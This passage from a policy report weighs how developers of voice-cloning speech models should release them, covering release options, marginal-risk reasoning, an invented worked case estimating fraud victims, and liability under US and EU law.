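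The GPT-4o card is the only document discussed here in which a developer describes using post-training to reduce imitation rather than improve it. It doesn't report how often the model imitated users before and after that training, so the training's effect is unknown. The classifier may have prevented most of the imitation. That classifier runs on OpenAI's servers, so a developer who publishes weights couldn't rely on one in the same way.

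The same card includes a persuasion experiment in which OpenAI compared how far AI-generated and human audio changed people's political opinions. The experiment did not test impersonation, because listeners did not have to believe they were hearing a particular person. An assessor who saw "voice" and "persuasion" in a list of tests could easily assume that it covered impersonation too.

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with speech. Its system card lists the use of people's likenesses without consent as a new risk. To check consent, the accompanying app asked people to record themselves before others could put them in videos. The recording served to confirm their identity and capture their appearance and voice.

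## Deciding whether and how to release a tuned model

Once a developer has measured the uplift from tuning and how often the finished model's clones pass, it has to decide what to release. It can offer the base checkpoint or the tuned model, allow downloads or only online use, and include voice cloning or leave it out.

### Five ways to release

| Release | Frauds it hinders | What honest users lose | How it can be undone |
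|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint only | Live calls and attacks on strict voice authentication, slightly | Reliability | Outsiders tune the weights |
| Model tuned without a similarity reward | Attacks on voice authentication and calls to people who know the voice, slightly | Perhaps some likeness | Outsiders tune it further, if they have the weights |
| Fixed voices, encoder withheld | All impersonation of particular people | The ability to use their own voice | An outsider builds a replacement encoder |
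| Cloning through a service with consent checks | All impersonation of particular people, as far as the checks work | Offline use and some privacy | Impersonators pass the checks or steal accounts |
| Everything published | None | Nothing | The developer can't withdraw it |

None of these does much to stop a fraudster who poses as someone the victim doesn't know, such as a bank employee, though a service can at least look for suspicious accounts and scripts.

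Publishing only the base checkpoint still gives outsiders the model they need to repeat the tuning. Gao and colleagues tuned theirs with only 1,000 updates, and other developers have published similar methods. Once one outsider posts a tuned version, others can use it without doing the tuning themselves. Meanwhile, honest users of the official release get more skipped words and spoiled recordings than they would with the tuned model. Withholding the tuned model makes more sense if the tuning relied on something outsiders can't easily get, such as a large private collection of listeners' ratings.

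Honest users may lose little if the developer leaves similarity out of the reward. With LatinX, listeners heard no improvement in likeness when training pairs were chosen partly by SIM. Dropping the reward would mainly remove whatever help it gives attackers against voice authentication. The developer would still have to test the tuned model, because tuning for expressive speech can make a fake distress call more convincing even as SIM falls.

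Withholding the encoder has a much larger effect while it lasts. Kyutai chose this over a watermark for its 2025 model, explaining on the model card that users can easily switch off a watermark in an open model and that existing watermarks hadn't survived its early experiments. The protection ends when somebody builds a replacement encoder, as happened with MegaTTS 3, or when the developer changes its policy, as Kyutai did with Pocket TTS. Patients and dubbing studios lose most from fixed voices, though a developer can encode a voice for them after checking consent.

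Offering the model as a service keeps cloning available and lets the developer suspend a customer or trace a recording. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, warn against assuming that closed models are safer without examining how well their defences work. The Consumer Reports test found that some of those defences are no more than a box to tick. Kapoor and colleagues also note that running a model locally matters in fields such as healthcare, where an organisation may not be free to send its data elsewhere. A clinic making a voice for a patient might prefer open weights for that reason.

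Open weights also let outside researchers test a model and let detector makers generate as much training speech as they need. But the developer can't monitor use or recall copies. Developers can build safeguards into the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that these will resist only some degree of tampering.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release to limited groups among the ways to reduce risk. A developer can start with a service and publish the weights later, but can't restrict the model to a service after publishing the weights, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Uncertain evidence is a good reason to start with the service.

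### The case for counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. They propose that a developer name the threat and the likely criminals, describe the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk. They also say the developer should consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions.

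The argument is strong for voice cloning. Gao and colleagues list an English SIM of 0.772 for a version of FireRedTTS3, a model that anyone can download. If another company withholds a model that scores 0.77, a fraudster can use FireRedTTS3 instead, while patients, translators and small firms lose a tool they might have preferred. The withheld model might also have come with a better watermark or clearer documentation than the one people use instead. The effort spent restricting one model could go into defences that work against all of them, such as payment controls.

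The added-risk argument doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models add considerable risk of fake sexual images, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop. The open models are easier for non-experts to use, and people can tune them to depict a particular person. Voice cloning is more like that case than like a chatbot repeating facts from Wikipedia.

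Kapoor and colleagues examined the analysis of voice-cloning scams in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019). They found that it identified the threat clearly but made little direct comparison with closed models or other technologies. They treat this as a gap in the evidence, not as evidence that the added risk is low. A developer who cites marginal risk without measuring it is relying on a conclusion that Kapoor and colleagues didn't reach. They also say that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way to weigh the added benefits against the added risk.

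### Why small steps can add up

Ovadya and Whittlestone had already described a difficulty with this kind of reasoning, the "slow drip problem". Research advances so gradually that it is hard to say which step makes it dangerous. Suppose each new public model raises the share of clones that pass by two percentage points, and every developer regards a rise of less than three as negligible. After ten releases the share has risen from 50% to 70%, and no developer has reported a problem.

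*International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small increases in risk can add up to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology unless someone first sets a tolerable level of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using comparisons with earlier open releases to justify new ones, because nobody can withdraw open weights if the total risk turns out to be too high.

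Even a model that only matches its rivals can increase the risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied AI companies that reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They argue that misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. All three conditions are doubtful for speech. Many fraudsters couldn't install an obscure research model but could use a well-known one with a simple website. Criminals may also gain from using two cloning tools, since researchers have used a clone from one service to pass another's consent check.

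Likeness, which is all that SIM measures, is also only part of what makes a cloning model useful to criminals. Ovadya and Whittlestone ask whether misuse requires expertise and whether the tool fits into an existing operation, such as a phone scam. A gang with a working call centre may gain more from a model that answers quickly in the victims' language than from a slightly better likeness.

This position also has weaknesses. Nobody has set a tolerable level of voice fraud, and without one the worry about accumulation could count against every release, however useful. One company's restraint doesn't stop others from publishing, a problem Ovadya and Whittlestone themselves list. Risk also doesn't have to accumulate, because better defences can offset better models. If banks stopped treating a voice as proof of identity, a rise in SIM would matter less to them.

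Much of the dispute is about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. A speech developer could report both. Comparing the model with today's best public tools shows roughly what withholding it would prevent. Comparing it with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2023, shows how much easier impersonation has become since then, which banks and regulators need to know.

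For a single release, the comparison with today's tools deserves more weight, because only that comparison shows what the decision can change. But it has to cover speed, language, cost and ease of use as well as likeness, so comparing SIM scores alone is not enough for a marginal-risk analysis.

### A worked decision

In an invented case, a company has tuned a speech model and raised its English SIM from 0.74 to 0.77, a score several public models already reach. The tuned model starts speaking after 0.2 seconds, while public models with comparable likeness take 1.5 seconds. It also speaks a language that public models handle badly and that has ten million speakers. In listening tests with people who know the cloned speakers, the company counted a clone as passing if it was complete, had the right words and convinced the listener.

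| Single attempts that pass | Base checkpoint | Tuned model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| New language | 52% | 58% | 9% |

In English, tuning raised the pass rate by three points, with a margin of error of about ±3.5, and the tuned model only matches the best public one. In the new language, its pass rate is 49 points higher than that of any public model. The base checkpoint accounts for 43 of those points, so publishing only that checkpoint would remove little of the risk. An assessor who saw only the English results would probably approve full publication.

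*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms, since a small percentage increase in a common harm can be far worse than a large one in a rare harm. Suppose that gangs make 5,000 family emergency calls a year in the new language, using whatever cloning tool is best. Suppose also that 1% of the calls succeed when the clone fails to convince, and 2% when it convinces. Then:

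victims = calls × (1% + 1% × pass rate)

| Model available to the gangs | Calls per year | Victims per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 5,000 | 55 |
| Base checkpoint | 5,000 | 76 |
| Tuned model | 5,000 | 79 |
| Tuned model, with automated calls | 10,000 | 158 |

Tuning adds about three victims a year, and the release as a whole adds about 24. If the model's speed allowed gangs to automate the conversation and make twice as many calls, there would be another 79 victims. The number of calls is therefore the most important thing to learn, and listening tests can't measure it. The company could ask police and telephone companies how many such calls people now receive, and whether a shortage of callers who speak the language limits the number.

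The benefits are also largest in the new language. A speaker of that language who is losing the ability to speak can't get a good synthetic voice from any public model, whereas an English speaker has several to choose from. The shortage of good tools makes the release both risky and valuable, so refusing to offer the language at all would be a poor choice.

On this evidence, the company should offer the tuned model through a service with cloning in both languages. The consent check should include proof that doesn't depend on the voice. Clinics that need to work offline could receive the weights under contract. The company should not yet publish the multilingual weights, even without the encoder, because an outsider might replace it within months. Meanwhile, the company should give speech samples to detector makers and warn banks where people speak the new language.

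An English-only version is a better candidate for publication, because withholding it would protect few people. Before publishing it, the company should compare it with fast public models as well as accurate ones. Kyutai reports that its 2025 model starts speaking 220 milliseconds after receiving the first text. Pocket TTS can clone voices and runs in real time on an ordinary processor, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. If a fast public model passed nearly as often as the company's, the English version would lose its speed advantage, and the company could publish it in full.

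The company should write down in advance what would change its decision. Withholding the weights would no longer achieve much if a public model came within five points of the tuned model's pass rate in the new language, at similar speed. The company would have to run the same test on the public model, because a rival's published SIM doesn't establish its pass rate. The case for publication would also be stronger if people in a role-play complied with a stranger's voice as often as with a good clone, at least if callers rather than software still limited the number of calls.

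If the consent check accepts many clones, or police trace frauds to the service, the company should suspend cloning for new customers until it has fixed the cause. If the tuned model passes bank voice checks far more often than the base checkpoint, the company could serve the base checkpoint instead, or retune without the similarity reward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for repeating an evaluation. For this model, sensible triggers would be support for another language, a large cut in delay or cost, and any further tuning.

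### Who is liable when a fraudster uses the model

The fraudster is liable but often impossible to find, so victims may seek compensation from the bank, the telephone company or the developer. US rules generally require a bank to refund a consumer if an impostor moves money out of the account electronically, but generally not if the victim sends the money, as Del Mastro did.

No U.S. federal law makes a developer automatically liable when a stranger uses its speech model for fraud. A victim would usually have to sue under state law, for negligence or a defective product. Courts are often reluctant to blame a company for somebody else's crime unless the crime was foreseeable, and product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses. Courts also have not settled whether Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide, covers speech that a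 company's own model generates. A claim would probably be strongest against a service that had received warnings about an account and left it open.

Regulators can act against companies too. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that carried the New Hampshire robocalls, agreed to pay $1 million. The Federal Communications Commission did not fine the company whose software made the clone. The Federal Trade Commission has banned impersonation of businesses and government agencies since April 2024. That year it also proposed banning impersonation of individuals, and holding suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that their product would be used for it. A developer should check whether that proposal has become law.

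Developers face more legal risk when they themselves sell a particular person's voice. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue some of their claims against Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices without permission. That case concerns people whose voices are cloned, who have different legal claims from people defrauded with a cloned voice.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. If a scammer imitated a child's voice to fake a kidnapping, the parent could not use the directive to recover the ransom, but might have a claim for psychological injury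 if a court found that a defect in the model had caused it.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably protects a university that publishes a model for research, but whether it protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to a paid service is less clear. Someone who substantially modifies a model and then puts it on the market can count as a manufacturer, and this might include a business that restores a missing encoder and sells access.

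European victims depend mainly on national laws, which vary, to recover financial losses. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove. Fines under the AI Act for unmarked audio don't compensate victims. A speaker may be able to claim damages under data protection law if a service processed their recording unlawfully.

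The argument that a release adds little marginal risk may be weaker in court than in a release meeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognised a risk, adopted safeguards and then weakened them because a rival had done so would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable. They compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues offer this as a possibility, not a full legal analysis. The comparison also fits fraud with a single cloned voice less well, because the victim usually hears the output of one model. Even so, a developer should not assume that the existence of equally good public models would excuse it from liability.
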